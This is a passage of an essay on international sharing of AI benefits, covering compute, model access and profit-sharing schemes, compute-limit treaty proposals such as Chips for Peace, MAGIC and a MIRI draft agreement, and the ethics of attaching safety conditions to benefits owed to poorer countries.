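# Conditional and unconditional sharing of AI benefits: justice, leverage and safety

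## What AI benefit sharing is and why people want it

International AI benefit sharing means deliberate efforts to speed up or widen other countries' access to the economic and social gains from artificial intelligence. A subsidised data centre, a cheaper chatbot subscription and a cash transfer funded from an AI company's profits can all count. Ordinary trade does not count, but it is hard to distinguish from benefit sharing. For example, a company that charges less in Kenya than in Norway may be doing so to maximise its profit.

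Governments take an interest in benefit sharing because few countries produce the most advanced AI systems. These systems, known as frontier AI, are the most capable general-purpose models of their day. They can write software, answer scientific questions or draft a contract, whereas a narrow system does one job, such as reading X-rays. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) lists the United States and China as the main hosts of frontier developers, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates trying to join them. The report, written for the research organisation GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), surveys the forms that sharing could take and the reasons for it. Here, a leading state is one that hosts frontier developers or controls the chips they need, and a recipient state is one that is offered benefits.

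Sharing is conditional if the leading state withholds or withdraws the benefit unless the recipient does something in return. It is unconditional if the benefit does not depend on what the recipient agrees to or does. Conditions can include diplomatic support or exclusive contracts, but the most important here are safety conditions, which are meant to lower the risk of catastrophe from AI. For example, a recipient might have to admit inspectors or cap the size of its training runs, the long computations that produce a new model.

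### What a leading state could share

Dennis and colleagues sort the options by stage of production: the inputs to an AI system, the finished system, and the money it earns.

The inputs to AI are data, skilled people, knowledge of training methods and, most importantly, compute, the computing power that developers use to train models and that they or their customers use to run them. Compute comes from specialised chips, mostly graphics processors, and training with more of it generally produces a more capable model. The compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost an estimated $78 million, and Dennis and colleagues thought that a single training run might cost as much as $1 billion by 2027. Compute is also scarce, because single companies dominate some steps in making the chips, such as Nvidia in design and the Dutch firm ASML in the lithography machines that print the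 circuits. A donor can ship chips to a recipient or give it time on machines that stay elsewhere. In October 2026 the UN Development Programme signed a partnership on African AI with the GSMA, the trade association of mobile network operators. The partnership's stated priority is better access to compute, according to Whitehead (2026), in *UNDP and GSMA Partner on African AI*.

Sharing access means letting people use a finished system without the expense of building one. They might use it through an application, or through an API, which lets their own software send requests to a model on the supplier's servers. Or the developer might publish the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Regional pricing, which means charging less in poorer countries, is one way to widen access. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a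 month, with no discount for poorer countries. A year's subscription came to at least a fifth of average income per person in the countries the World Bank classes as low-income. Lower prices there would help, but customers in rich countries could disguise their location to get them, and some developers were already running at a loss.

The best-known plan for sharing money comes from *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019). AI companies would pledge, before they have any prospect of extreme profits, to give part of such profits away for the benefit of humanity. In the sample schedule, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on profits above 10%. A profit of $5 trillion in a world economy of $268 trillion would therefore yield about $488 billion. The longer version,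 from the Future of Humanity Institute, a former Oxford research centre, describes a windfall on this scale as unlikely but not implausible.

Companies have since made pledges too, though not always to benefit people in other countries. In October 2026, Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund that will start with 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approve. Diamandis (2026) counts it among the first serious attempts to give ordinary Americans a piece of the AI economy in *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI*, an investor's newsletter.

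Recipients may well prefer money, since they can spend it on AI or on anything else. Compute is of little use to a country without engineers, and an AI subscription is of little use to someone offline. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, and in Sub-Saharan Africa only 37% were online in 2023. The forms also differ in how easily the giver can take them back. A supplier can cut off cloud computing or API access at any time, but it cannot recall published weights and will struggle to recover cash. This matters for conditional sharing, because a threat to withdraw a benefit works only if the supplier still controls it.

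### Three motives

Dennis and colleagues find three motives behind the calls for sharing, and they describe two of them, growth and self-determination, as altruistic.

One argument for sharing the benefits of AI is that it could help poor countries grow. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty. AI could raise productivity and improve health care, schooling and farming in poor countries, but they have fewer computers and worse internet connections, so the gains may reach them late. They could even fall further behind, because many of them compete in world markets on cheap labour, and AI that substitutes for labour would erode that advantage. Their public debts also leave little room for costly industrial policy, according to the Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (November 2026), which recommends that they concentrate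 on adopting the technology. Philanthropy covers part of the cost. The Gates Foundation has pledged $1 billion over two years for work such as training models on local languages and advising small farmers (Pollard, 2026, *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality as foundation pledges $1B*).

Markets already widen access to AI models, which weakens the case for sharing them deliberately. Prices for using a given level of AI have fallen fast, and by the time of the GovAI report people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's freely available Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times. The case for sharing compute is less affected because compute remains scarce. The case for sharing profits is hardly affected, since profits go to shareholders unless someone redirects them.

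Technological self-determination is a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and interests, without undue outside control. A country could grow richer from imported AI and still lack this capacity. Its hospitals and tax offices might run on systems that foreigners designed and can switch off, and its best engineers might leave. By one count, only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022. Recipients voice this worry themselves. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) reports that delegates at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 warned that fragmentation could isolate emerging markets and concentrate advanced computing in rich economies. If self-determination is the goal, the form of sharing matters a great deal. Training programmes and compute can build a domestic industry,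 whereas cheap subscriptions may deepen reliance on foreign suppliers. Strict terms, such as a ban on developing rival models, can also defeat the purpose.

The remaining motive is geopolitical. Leading states want markets for their companies and partners for their foreign policy. The United States pledged $100 million in 2024 through its Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, and China's Global AI Governance Initiative lists "shared benefits" among its fundamental principles. Leading states may also want other countries to have defensive tools, such as software that detects cyberattacks or new epidemics, because both can spread across borders.

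Benefit sharing could also encourage cooperation on safety. Every state may gain if all of them follow common safety standards, but each has a reason to leave the burden to others, especially if it hopes to build its own AI industry. Making access to benefits conditional on taking part could give states a reason to join. Sharing might also ease a race between developers, because a country that expects a decent portion of the gains loses less by coming second. Dennis and colleagues warn, however, that powerful states could also use conditional access to coerce others.

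Most proposals mix these motives. For example, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists technology transfer and development funds for poorer countries as elements of safety governance, but the reasons it gives for them are about the digital divide.

### Sharing benefits and sharing power

How much a leading state will share depends on how sharing affects its own position. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on the US government's options, Justen (2024) distinguishes benefit sharing from power sharing. Benefit sharing, in Justen's narrower sense, leaves the balance of power between provider and recipient roughly as it was, while power sharing strengthens the recipient enough to change that balance. Providing money, a new medicine or monitored use of an American model would normally count as benefit sharing. Providing the weights of a frontier model, offensive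 military technology or a veto over how to develop or deploy the most advanced systems counts as power sharing.

The line is fuzzy, as Justen says. A very large and irrevocable payment starts to resemble a transfer of power. An invitation to a conference is a courtesy, but it also gives the guest some power if the attendees decide which models get built. A provider can also adjust how much power a single benefit gives the recipient. It can share a model one to three generations behind its best, or a narrow medical model instead of a general one. It can also monitor how people use the model, slow it down, or keep the ability to cut it off.

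The distinction matters because sharing ordinary benefits and sharing power can win different concessions. Justen's hard case is a United States that wants China to stop developing extremely advanced AI. Ordinary benefits might not be enough, since China would have given up its own programme while the United States kept the technology and could break its word. Only a share of power would give China something the United States could not take away. A small state without a frontier programme would give up far less by accepting safety rules, and might accept them in return for far less.

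Recipients have their own reasons to care about the line between benefits and power. A recipient who wants growth can be content with benefits in Justen's sense, but one who wants self-determination needs some of what Justen counts as power, which a leading state has most reason to keep.

### Two rationales and where they collide

One argument for sharing is that a leading state owes other countries a share of AI's benefits. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, hold that "everyone has a claim to benefit materially" from the invention and use of advanced technologies. Both are philosophers at Google DeepMind, writing in their own names. They argue from human rights, beneficence, the unfairness of letting birthplace determine a person's prospects, the shared knowledge on which every inventor draws, and injustice in the world economy. O'Keefe and colleagues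 add that humanity at large will have borne the risks of developing the technology. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh separate the claim to material benefit from any right to a say in how the technology is governed, so their claim falls mostly on the benefit side of Justen's distinction. They do not specify how much is owed or require a particular method of sharing. Free release, affordable sale and the redistribution of profits could each satisfy the claim in the right circumstances.

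The other answer is that sharing gives a leading state something to trade. Justen supports altruistic sharing but is mainly interested in bargains that leave every party better off, such as giving allies monitored access to frontier models if they act at home against the spread of weaponised AI. The benefit is then offered in exchange for something, and its size depends on what the other side would accept. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes AI institutions modelled partly on nuclear ones, notes in a footnote that one line of argument for sharing with the global South is moral, but that many international agreements look more like "deals". Its example is the Convention on Biological Diversity, whose protocols can be read as an exchange of benefits for genetic resources or for biosafety.

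The two answers recommend the same act until the leading state attaches a condition to it. Both support a subsidised computing centre in Nairobi, one because the centre is part of what is owed and the other because it wins the leading state a partner.

If leading states owe other countries a share of AI's benefits, demanding inspections in return seems like a borrower refusing to repay a loan until the lender agrees to a further favour. But if a leading state hands the share over freely, it seems to give the recipient no reason to cap its training runs, and it gives up something it could have bargained with.

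Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept limits on sharing the knowledge behind a technology that can do serious harm as well as good. They want its benefits shared in another way, such as through tools and services that carry less risk. This limits what leading states share, whereas a safety condition requires the recipient to do something before it gets anything. A person could accept the limit and still object to the condition.

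### A numerical example

A small example makes the dispute easier to follow. All its figures are inventions, in arbitrary units, and they describe no real country.

- R, a recipient state, gets 10 from AI through ordinary trade.
- Meeting a safety condition would cost R 6, in delayed projects, say, and in the intrusion of inspectors. This is R's compliance cost.
- L, a leading state, can offer R a package worth 9 to R, on top of what R gets from trade.

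The 9 is the value of the package to R, which may be more or less than L spends on it. R's outside option, which is what it gets if it refuses L's offer, is 10, provided that L leaves ordinary trade alone and no rival supplier makes R an offer.

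## Kinds of conditions and the proposals that use them

In the numerical example, R loses 6 by meeting the condition. In practice, the loss would depend on what the leading state asks for. A country gives up little by promising not to misuse a donated data centre, but it could lose an industry by promising never to train a large model. Proposals also differ in what a state loses by refusing. Under some, it loses only an extra package, like L's 9, while under others it also loses some of the ordinary trade that gives R its 10.

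### Five kinds of condition

The narrowest conditions cover only how the recipient uses what is shared. A supplier might send chips on the condition that the recipient does not train dangerous models on them, or it might log how people use a model it shares. The recipient can still use chips from elsewhere as it likes, and if it refuses the condition, it loses only that benefit.

Technical controls can back up the promise. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, suggests mechanisms on exported chips that would block certain risky uses, but describes the idea as speculative. A simpler method is to limit the speed of the connections between chips. Training a model requires much faster connections than running one, so chips with slow connections can still run models for users but are of little use for a large training run. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe this method in *An International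 Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but expect that owners could get around remote monitoring on today's chips. They estimate that secure on-chip controls are two to five years away, with weaker versions possible within months. Such controls also affect whether the supplier can take the benefit back, since after a chip ships, the recipient must return it or the supplier must be able to disable it remotely.

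A leading state can go further and require the recipient to regulate its own AI industry, whoever supplied the chips. The recipient might have to make frontier developers test their models for dangerous capabilities before release, and make cloud companies report their largest customers. Such a law places little burden on a country without frontier developers. A state that refuses could lose a package of benefits or part of its trade. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a scheme that restricts trade, which Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023. An international organisation would certify states that meet its standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. If a recipient repeals its law, the leading state can reconsider trade with it and stop any benefit provided year by year, such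 as subsidised subscriptions, but it cannot take back the training it has given to engineers. It may also fail to notice if officials stop enforcing the law without repealing it.

A limit on training compute forbids some projects however carefully a developer runs them. Proposals usually state the limit in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs during training. GPT-4 took more than 10^25 FLOP. Inspectors have to use sales records, electricity readings, cameras and visits to find out how many chips a country has and what they are doing. The recipient therefore gives up the chance of a frontier industry and also admits foreign inspectors to its data centres. How much it gives up depends on the limit, and the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed start to regulate at points from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. The benefit is often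 compute itself, since a country without chips cannot break the limit. To take that benefit back, the supplier has to recover the chips or disable them.

Requiring treaty membership sets a condition on a state's legal status and only indirectly on its conduct. A member accepts the duties in the treaty, which may include regulation and a compute limit, and usually any rules the treaty's governing body adopts later. A non-member does not receive the benefit even if it follows every safety rule. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is a difficult case. It does not belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits nuclear inspectors under a separate arrangement. Scher and colleagues suggest the same solution for AI, which would in effect reward conduct without requiring a signature. An expelled state loses any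 benefit that members receive continuously, but it keeps what it has already learned, and also its hardware unless the treaty provides otherwise.

Other conditions have nothing to do with AI safety. A supplier may insist that the recipient buy only from it, or a government may expect support in a diplomatic dispute. The benefit can be anything from a cloud contract to a loan. Meeting these conditions serves the giver but doesn't change the risk of catastrophe. An exclusive contract also makes withdrawing the benefit more effective, because the recipient has no other supplier.

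Some demands are hard to classify. A rule that keeps a rival's chips out of a shared data centre may protect the supplier's market but may also help inspectors account for every chip in the building. One test is whether the supplier would drop the rule if the recipient offered the same assurance in another way, such as by letting inspectors monitor the rival's chips too.

### Benefits in return for restraint

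*Chips for Peace*, by O'Keefe, who also led the work on the Windfall Clause, proposes that member states make three commitments. They would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of safe systems, and work together to stop non-members from undercutting the first two commitments. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core because they control most of the chip supply chain, but most states willing to accept all three commitments could join.

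The main safety condition is domestic regulation. O'Keefe wants standards that address only catastrophic risks, so they would not cover models without dangerous capabilities or set a general limit on training compute. Each member would write the standards into its own law. International experts would inspect the results, and members would review one another, as in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering.

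O'Keefe writes that benefit sharing in this plan "compensates states for the costs associated with safety regulation and nonproliferation." O'Keefe also regards using AI's gains to lift the whole world economy as a moral imperative, so the plan rests on both rationales for sharing. Recipients could choose from subsidised access to frontier models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity to run them, training for local experts, and cash. O'Keefe wants likely recipients to help shape these commitments from the beginning.

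Benefits would go "especially to member states in the Global South", which leaves some room for sharing with outsiders. Access to chips would be more restricted. Members could use export controls on hardware and cloud computing to keep high-risk AI away from non-members, and a member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software. In the example, R would gain something like the 9 by complying, but it could also lose part of the 10 by refusing.

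O'Keefe worries that a recipient could collect chips and model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. Benefits would therefore have to strengthen recipients yet be safe to give to a state that might defect. O'Keefe does not claim to know how to achieve both. The items on the list that members could most easily cut off, such as subsidised access, also leave a recipient most dependent.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, tie benefits more firmly to membership. MAGIC would be a single, highly secure laboratory, the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Everywhere else, a moratorium would apply to training runs above a threshold, which they suggest setting at 10^24 FLOP. Signatories would order cloud companies on their territory to block such runs and would verify one another's enforcement. Work on narrow systems could continue.

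In return, signatories would share equitably in what the laboratory produces. Hausenloy and colleagues expect scientific results first, perhaps in medicine, and large economic gains later if the laboratory builds general systems that people can control. The laboratory might also run a "compute bank" that lends computing power remotely. Hausenloy and colleagues describe membership as a core incentive, because it would give states a say in AI's direction that they would otherwise lack. Non-signatories, and signatories that broke the rules, would face export controls on AI chips, chip designs and the machines that make them.

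A membership condition is poorly suited to the early benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that giving a scientific result to one more country costs almost nothing, which makes it easy to distribute results equitably among members. But for the same reason, withholding a cancer treatment from a non-member would save the members almost nothing. The consortium also could not take such a result back from a state that later left, though it could stop lending that state compute or paying it a share of profits.

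### A duty to share with everyone

A month later, one of the three published a treaty text with quite different terms, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023). States would prohibit AI systems that took more than 10^24 FLOP to develop and regulate those above 10^21. They would also report where they keep large concentrations of advanced chips and negotiate rules for admitting independent investigators.

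Under Article VII, parties would cooperate in good faith on measures to ensure that the benefits of safe AI "are distributed globally". The article sets no condition for recipients, so a country would not have to sign the treaty, regulate its developers or admit inspectors to qualify. No other article restricts chip sales to non-parties. The safety duties and the duty to share do not depend on each other. A party that broke the compute limit would violate the treaty, but nothing in Article VII would end its claim to a share.

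The sharing is therefore unconditional, but the duty is weak. Parties must cooperate on finding measures, and the article names no sum, deadline or institution. The compute limit also reduces what there is to share, because it covers the possession and use of AI systems as well as their development. On a plain reading, the limit would make it illegal to run GPT-4. A party could withdraw with six months' notice, and the treaty would not require it to return anything.

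### Access to chips as the reward

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) believe that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at all cognitive tasks, could lead to human extinction if developers build it before they know how to control it. Their draft agreement, to be led by the United States and China, would therefore halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

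The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. The limits would rule out repeating the training of some leading models of 2025, but people could keep using existing models. The draft also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips.

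Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared, continuously monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a small unmonitored cluster could do little harm. If inspectors could not verify what a facility's chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

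Members would be allowed to own and use AI chips, and could normally sell them to other members but not to non-members. Scher and colleagues call this a positive incentive to join. The articles create no development fund and no duty to share profits, although an appendix mentions pooled resources that would let countries benefit from AI without a full programme of their own. In terms of the example, L adds little to R's 10 and threatens to reduce it. Whether that is coercive depends partly on what R already had a claim to.

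Non-members could still rent chips located in member states, under monitoring, although Scher and colleagues note that members could ban this too, along with API access to models. Non-members might also face sanctions or visa bans. The draft permits military action as a last resort against any state, member or not, that is trying to build superintelligence.

This draft does more than the other three proposals to make the benefit recoverable. The coalition could order a member that broke the rules to give up hardware. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, under supervision, send its larger clusters abroad or destroy them. Sales of chipmaking machines, even to members, would need unanimous approval from the agreement's executive council, whose initial members would be the United States and China, because a country could join, build factories and withdraw. Chips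 wear out or become obsolete within a few years, but a factory can keep producing them.

Recovery is the weak point because it depends on the cooperation of a state that has decided to leave. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the precedent of North Korea, which withdrew from the NPT and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. They list stronger options, including kill switches and chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing a licence, but leave them out of the draft.

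These terms have been stable. An earlier treaty text, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, denies chips to non-parties in almost the same words, though the November 2025 draft relies less on a central international body and more on the American and Chinese governments. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 gives the same training limits, 16-chip threshold and notice period. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) published a conference version under the original title in July 2026, and its abstract keeps the FLOP limits and chip tracking.

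### Other meanings of "conditional"

"Conditional" has a different meaning in the "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" that Scholefield and colleagues recommend, where the condition triggers a pause. Developers could train models above a compute threshold under supervision, but if government AI safety institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the state concerned would have to ensure that development of the model stopped. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, first proposed the treaty in Time in 2024, building on the idea of "if-then commitments" that take effect when an AI system shows a specified dangerous capability. Scholefield and colleagues discuss benefit sharing as one incentive for states to sign, but the terms they recommend do not make any benefit depend on compliance.

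*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses "relaxation conditions" for the circumstances in which an agreement would loosen its limits on training, such as the end of a fixed period or an expert council's finding that the risk has fallen. It recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify when development could safely continue. Such terms affect R's compliance cost, which is lower for a five-year limit than for one with no foreseeable end.

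Finke also recommends letting members withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, compared with six in Miotti's proposal and twelve in MIRI's. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and members would need time to respond if an outsider started to build one. But short notice gives the other members less time to recover chips from a state that leaves.

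### The four proposals compared

| Proposal | Kind of condition | What a state that refuses goes without | Can members take the benefit back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe | Domestic regulation and membership | Most shared benefits; possibly frontier chips and cloud computing | Access yes; cash and training no |
| MAGIC, Hausenloy and colleagues | Membership and a compute limit | A share of the laboratory's results and profits; AI chips | Future payments and lent compute yes; scientific results no |
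| Compute-cap treaty, Miotti | None on the benefits; a compute limit applies to parties | Nothing | No provision |
| MIRI agreement, Scher and colleagues | Membership and a compute limit with inspection | AI chips and the machines to make them, but not monitored cloud access | Yes, if the departing state cooperates |

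## Whether a benefit that is owed may be offered on terms

Three of the four proposals withhold something from states that refuse their terms. If those states had no claim to it, this is ordinary bargaining. But an employer who owes a worker last month's wages may not hold them back until the worker gives up a holiday, even if the worker would rather lose the holiday than the money. Applied to AI, the objection has two premises and a conclusion:

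1. Recipient states, or their people, have a claim to some share of AI's gains.
2. Nobody may withhold what they owe in order to extract something further.
3. Therefore, leading states may not make that share conditional.

The conclusion covers only what leading states owe, so the size of the debt matters. Suppose L owes R 4 of the 9 in its package. If L makes the whole package conditional, R can accept and end up with 10 + 9 − 6 = 13, which is more than the 10 it gets from trade but less than the 14 it could claim without giving anything up. If L instead hands over the 4 and attaches its condition to the other 5, R will refuse, because it would lose 6 by complying. If L owed only 1, it would have 8 left to bargain with, and R would still accept.

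It also matters who holds the claim to the benefit. Governments negotiate the terms and can reject them, but the claim belongs to individuals on most of the possible grounds for it, and they may have had no say in the rejection.

### Grounds for a claim to a share

People in many countries helped to make AI systems by writing the text on which developers train models, labelling data, mining the metals in the chips and paying taxes that funded the underlying research. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025), a paper on public revenue from automation, gives a similar list and warns against assuming that the country that hosts or taxes a leading AI firm has the only legitimate claim to its profits. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) go further and object to the word "benefits" because it appears to deny that the profits have extractive roots.

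A country's contribution to AI supports a claim to a modest share of the benefits, and the size of that share would vary greatly between countries. A steelmaker is owed the price of its steel but no part of the carmaker's profits, and developers or their contractors have already paid data labellers an agreed wage. Developers still owe the difference between that wage and a fair one, plus something for material they took without paying. There is no accepted way to measure either amount. A country with many labellers and a large literature online would have a substantial claim, while a country where few people are online would have a small one, although its need may be greater. The developers' governments could collect the money through royalties or a withholding tax and pass it on through an international fund. Similar schemes have a discouraging record. Wiaterek and Snoeij point out that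 poorer countries have supplied genetic resources for research under several international agreements and usually have not received the resulting products in return.

Leading states also expose everyone else to the risk of an AI catastrophe without asking them. Gardiner (2004), in *Ethics and Global Climate Change*, describes the corresponding principle for emissions as a duty to clean up one's own mess. Rich countries have argued that they did not know what their early emissions would do, an excuse Gardiner finds weak. Leading AI developers could hardly use it, since several have themselves warned of catastrophic risks.

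Compensation for risk would depend on the danger, not on AI's profits. If L's laboratories gave R a 1% chance of losing 200, the expected loss would be 2, whether the laboratories made a fortune or went bankrupt. The developers and the governments that let them proceed would owe this compensation. Not every loss would qualify, however. In *After You* (1994), an article on climate negotiations, the philosopher Henry Shue restricts "harm" to being made worse off wrongfully, so a business ruined by a fair competitor has not suffered harm in this sense. Likewise, R's exporters could not demand compensation merely because automated factories abroad undercut them. Shue also holds that people who are wrongfully harming others ought to stop. R's main claim on this ground is therefore that L make its laboratories safer, with money as the second-best remedy.

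Human rights law provides a different kind of claim. Article 15 of the 1966 International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a UN treaty, recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) warns that the current concentration of compute, investment and decision-making could undermine this right.

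The Covenant does not set a percentage. It requires each party to work progressively towards fulfilling the right, using the resources it has, including through international assistance. A patient in R thus has a claim first against R's own government and only then against foreign ones. The claim is to useful applications, such as software that reads X-rays, and it would be hard to derive a quota of chips from it. China is a party to the Covenant, but the United States signed it in 1977 and never ratified it, so someone who thinks the right binds the United States has to defend it as a moral right.

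The duty to relieve poverty is probably the least disputed ground. It applies however people became poor, and whether or not they had anything to do with AI. What is owed is enough to bring people up to a decent minimum, which is a great deal in the poorest countries and nothing in the United Arab Emirates. Every country that can afford to help has this duty, so it applies to Norway as much as to the United States, though AI profits may raise what the United States can afford. Giving cash would fulfil the duty just as well as sharing AI.

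The argument from equality supports the largest share. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's point that birthplace should not determine a person's prospects lends support to this argument, although they do not say how much anyone owes. If everyone had an equal claim, a country with 2% of the world's people would get 2% of AI's gains, or more if the sharing also had to make up for existing inequality. Anyone with more than an equal share would owe some of it to others, wherever they live.

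Few governments would accept a debt of that size, but a person need not be a strict egalitarian to object to very large gaps. Shue reports that industrialised countries emitted 11.9 tons of carbon dioxide per person a year, against 1.1 tons in developing countries. He compares judging such a gap to judging a tennis ball that lands among the spectators, which is clearly out without anyone studying the line. The comparison between emissions and AI is imperfect because the atmosphere can absorb only a limited amount of carbon dioxide, so one country's excess uses up another's share, whereas someone in Ohio who uses a chatbot takes little from someone in Lagos. The comparison fits better if a treaty limits dangerous training worldwide, since permission to train would then be scarce and leading states would enter the treaty with the models they had already built.

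### Two ways to deny the claim

Some philosophers think foreigners have no claims based on equality. In *The Problem of Global Justice*, Nagel (2005) accepts that everyone has a duty to relieve extreme suffering and protect basic rights anywhere, but he thinks duties to limit economic inequality hold only among people who share a state. He argues that a state forces its laws on its citizens while treating them as joint authors, so it must justify the resulting inequalities to them. No world government does this to humanity as a whole.

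If Nagel is right, the largest claim disappears but the claim to poverty relief remains. The claims based on contribution and imposed risk seem to remain too, since strangers in different countries can owe one another wages or damages. The argument from equality might regain some force under a strict AI treaty. If a few governments wrote rules for everyone's data centres and enforced them with sanctions, people in R would live under coercively imposed rules. But they would have little part in writing those rules, so a defender of Nagel could reply that the relation still falls well short of citizenship.

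Posner and Weisbach (2013) argue in *International Paretianism* that a climate treaty should leave every state that joins better off, and that commentators should stop trying to use one to right past wrongs or redistribute wealth. States join treaties because they expect to gain from them. L's offer to R would pass the test of leaving every party better off, provided L gains too, and so would an offer of 7, which would leave R with 11. Both would pass even if L already owed R 4, because the test compares the treaty with what R has now, not with what R ought to have.

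The same reasoning can also support paying those who cause a problem to reduce it. Budolfson's *Political Realism, Feasibility Wedges, and Opportunities for Collective Action on Climate Change* sets out a realist argument that no climate regime is feasible if it makes the present citizens of powerful countries worse off. If so, the best available policy may be to compensate large emitters for cutting their emissions, although this seems unjust. In an AI counterpart, R would pay L to make L's own laboratories safer.

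The need for a feasible agreement may give R good reason to accept poor terms, but it does not cancel L's debt. L could also pay the debt outside the treaty, for instance through its aid budget, and negotiate safety separately. *Climate Justice*, a review of Posner and Weisbach's book on climate policy, agrees that aggressive ethical claims could wreck an agreement but argues that the book gives justice too small a role, since developed countries bear a special responsibility for the problem.

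Gardiner answers a similar argument by the philosopher Martino Traxler more practically. He says that if a treaty ignores the past, the countries that abandon it may be the poor ones, which it needs in the long run. This is less persuasive for AI than for climate. A large, poor country can undo other countries' emission cuts by burning coal, but a country without advanced chips cannot do much damage by leaving an AI treaty. Gardiner's answer therefore gives leading states hardly any practical reason to treat Malawi fairly, though it does give them one for treating India fairly.

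Uncertainty about the exact amount is a weaker objection than it looks. Gardiner cites the Marshall Plan, under which the United States gave aid to Europe after the Second World War. According to the economist Thomas Schelling, the recipients divided the aid without a formula. They examined one another's requests until they agreed, with a two-person committee to arbitrate if they could not.

### Why a debtor may not bargain with the debt

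Shue's work on climate gives the fullest defence of the premise that L may not use what it owes R as leverage. Shue asks whether rich countries may wait for poor ones to act before they act themselves.

Shue argues that it makes sense to call agreements fair or unfair, as people ordinarily do, only if some standards of fairness hold before anyone signs. By such a standard, Shue argues, rich countries were already using far more than their share of the atmosphere. They ought to cut the excess at their own expense, even if the negotiations fail. They may not offer the cuts in exchange for concessions, because that amounts to threatening to go on doing wrong, which Shue calls "simple bullying".

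Shue still expects poor countries to accept emissions far below what rich countries have enjoyed, which he describes as a sacrifice without precedent. Rich countries may ask for this sacrifice, but they may not count ending their own wrongdoing as something given in return.

Gardiner quotes the best-known line from an argument Shue made earlier, in 1992: "Even in an emergency one pawns the jewellery before selling the blankets." Shue means that justice does not permit anyone to tell poor countries to sell the blankets, their plans for development, so that rich countries can keep the jewellery, their way of life. Shue also worries that injustice compounds, because a country that has lost its share of a resource comes to the next negotiation poorer and weaker, and so is more likely to get unfair terms again.

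Conditions on AI benefits differ in how much they require the recipient to give up. *The unavoidability of justice – and order – in international climate politics* (Falkner, 2019) credits Shue with the distinction between subsistence emissions, which people need to live decently, and luxury emissions. A roughly similar distinction applies to AI. A condition that delayed diagnostic software in a recipient country's clinics would withhold a necessity. Most poor countries would give up less by promising never to train a frontier model, since few could afford to train one. But for a country with a real chance of building an AI industry, the same promise could close off a way out of poverty.

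### Claims with reciprocity built in

Some claims depend on what the claimant does. A worker who has never paid into a pension scheme is not owed a pension from it. If R's claim is like that, L can make sharing conditional on R's contribution to safety without withholding anything it owes.

Whether the claim depends on reciprocity in this way turns on why the benefit is owed. The data labeller has already done the work, so a new condition would make them earn the benefit twice. The victim of an imposed risk owes nothing in return to the person who imposed it, and a hungry person's claim to food does not depend on any service to the donor. Reciprocity is more plausible where the claim is to an equal share. People who want an equal part of the gains from a common project can reasonably be expected to carry part of its burdens, including the work of keeping AI from causing a catastrophe. But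 this reply supports only equal burdens, so L could ask R to admit inspectors or respect a training limit only if L did the same.

L might reply that it would be foolish to do its part while others do nothing. Shue answers with David Hume's image of a wall and an arch. A stone added to a wall does some good even if other people fail to bring theirs, but a stone in an arch is useless until all the others are in place. Shue thinks climate action is more like a wall, so each country should normally do its fair share even when others unfairly do not. Safety from AI may sometimes be more like an arch. If one reckless laboratory could cause a global catastrophe, a training cap observed by every other country might achieve little. That would be a reason for L to make its own cap depend on other countries' caps, but not to hold back diagnostic software, which helps patients in R whatever anyone else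 does. The image applies to R as well, which may not be reckless just because it is still waiting for what L owes it.

### Conditions that repeat an existing duty

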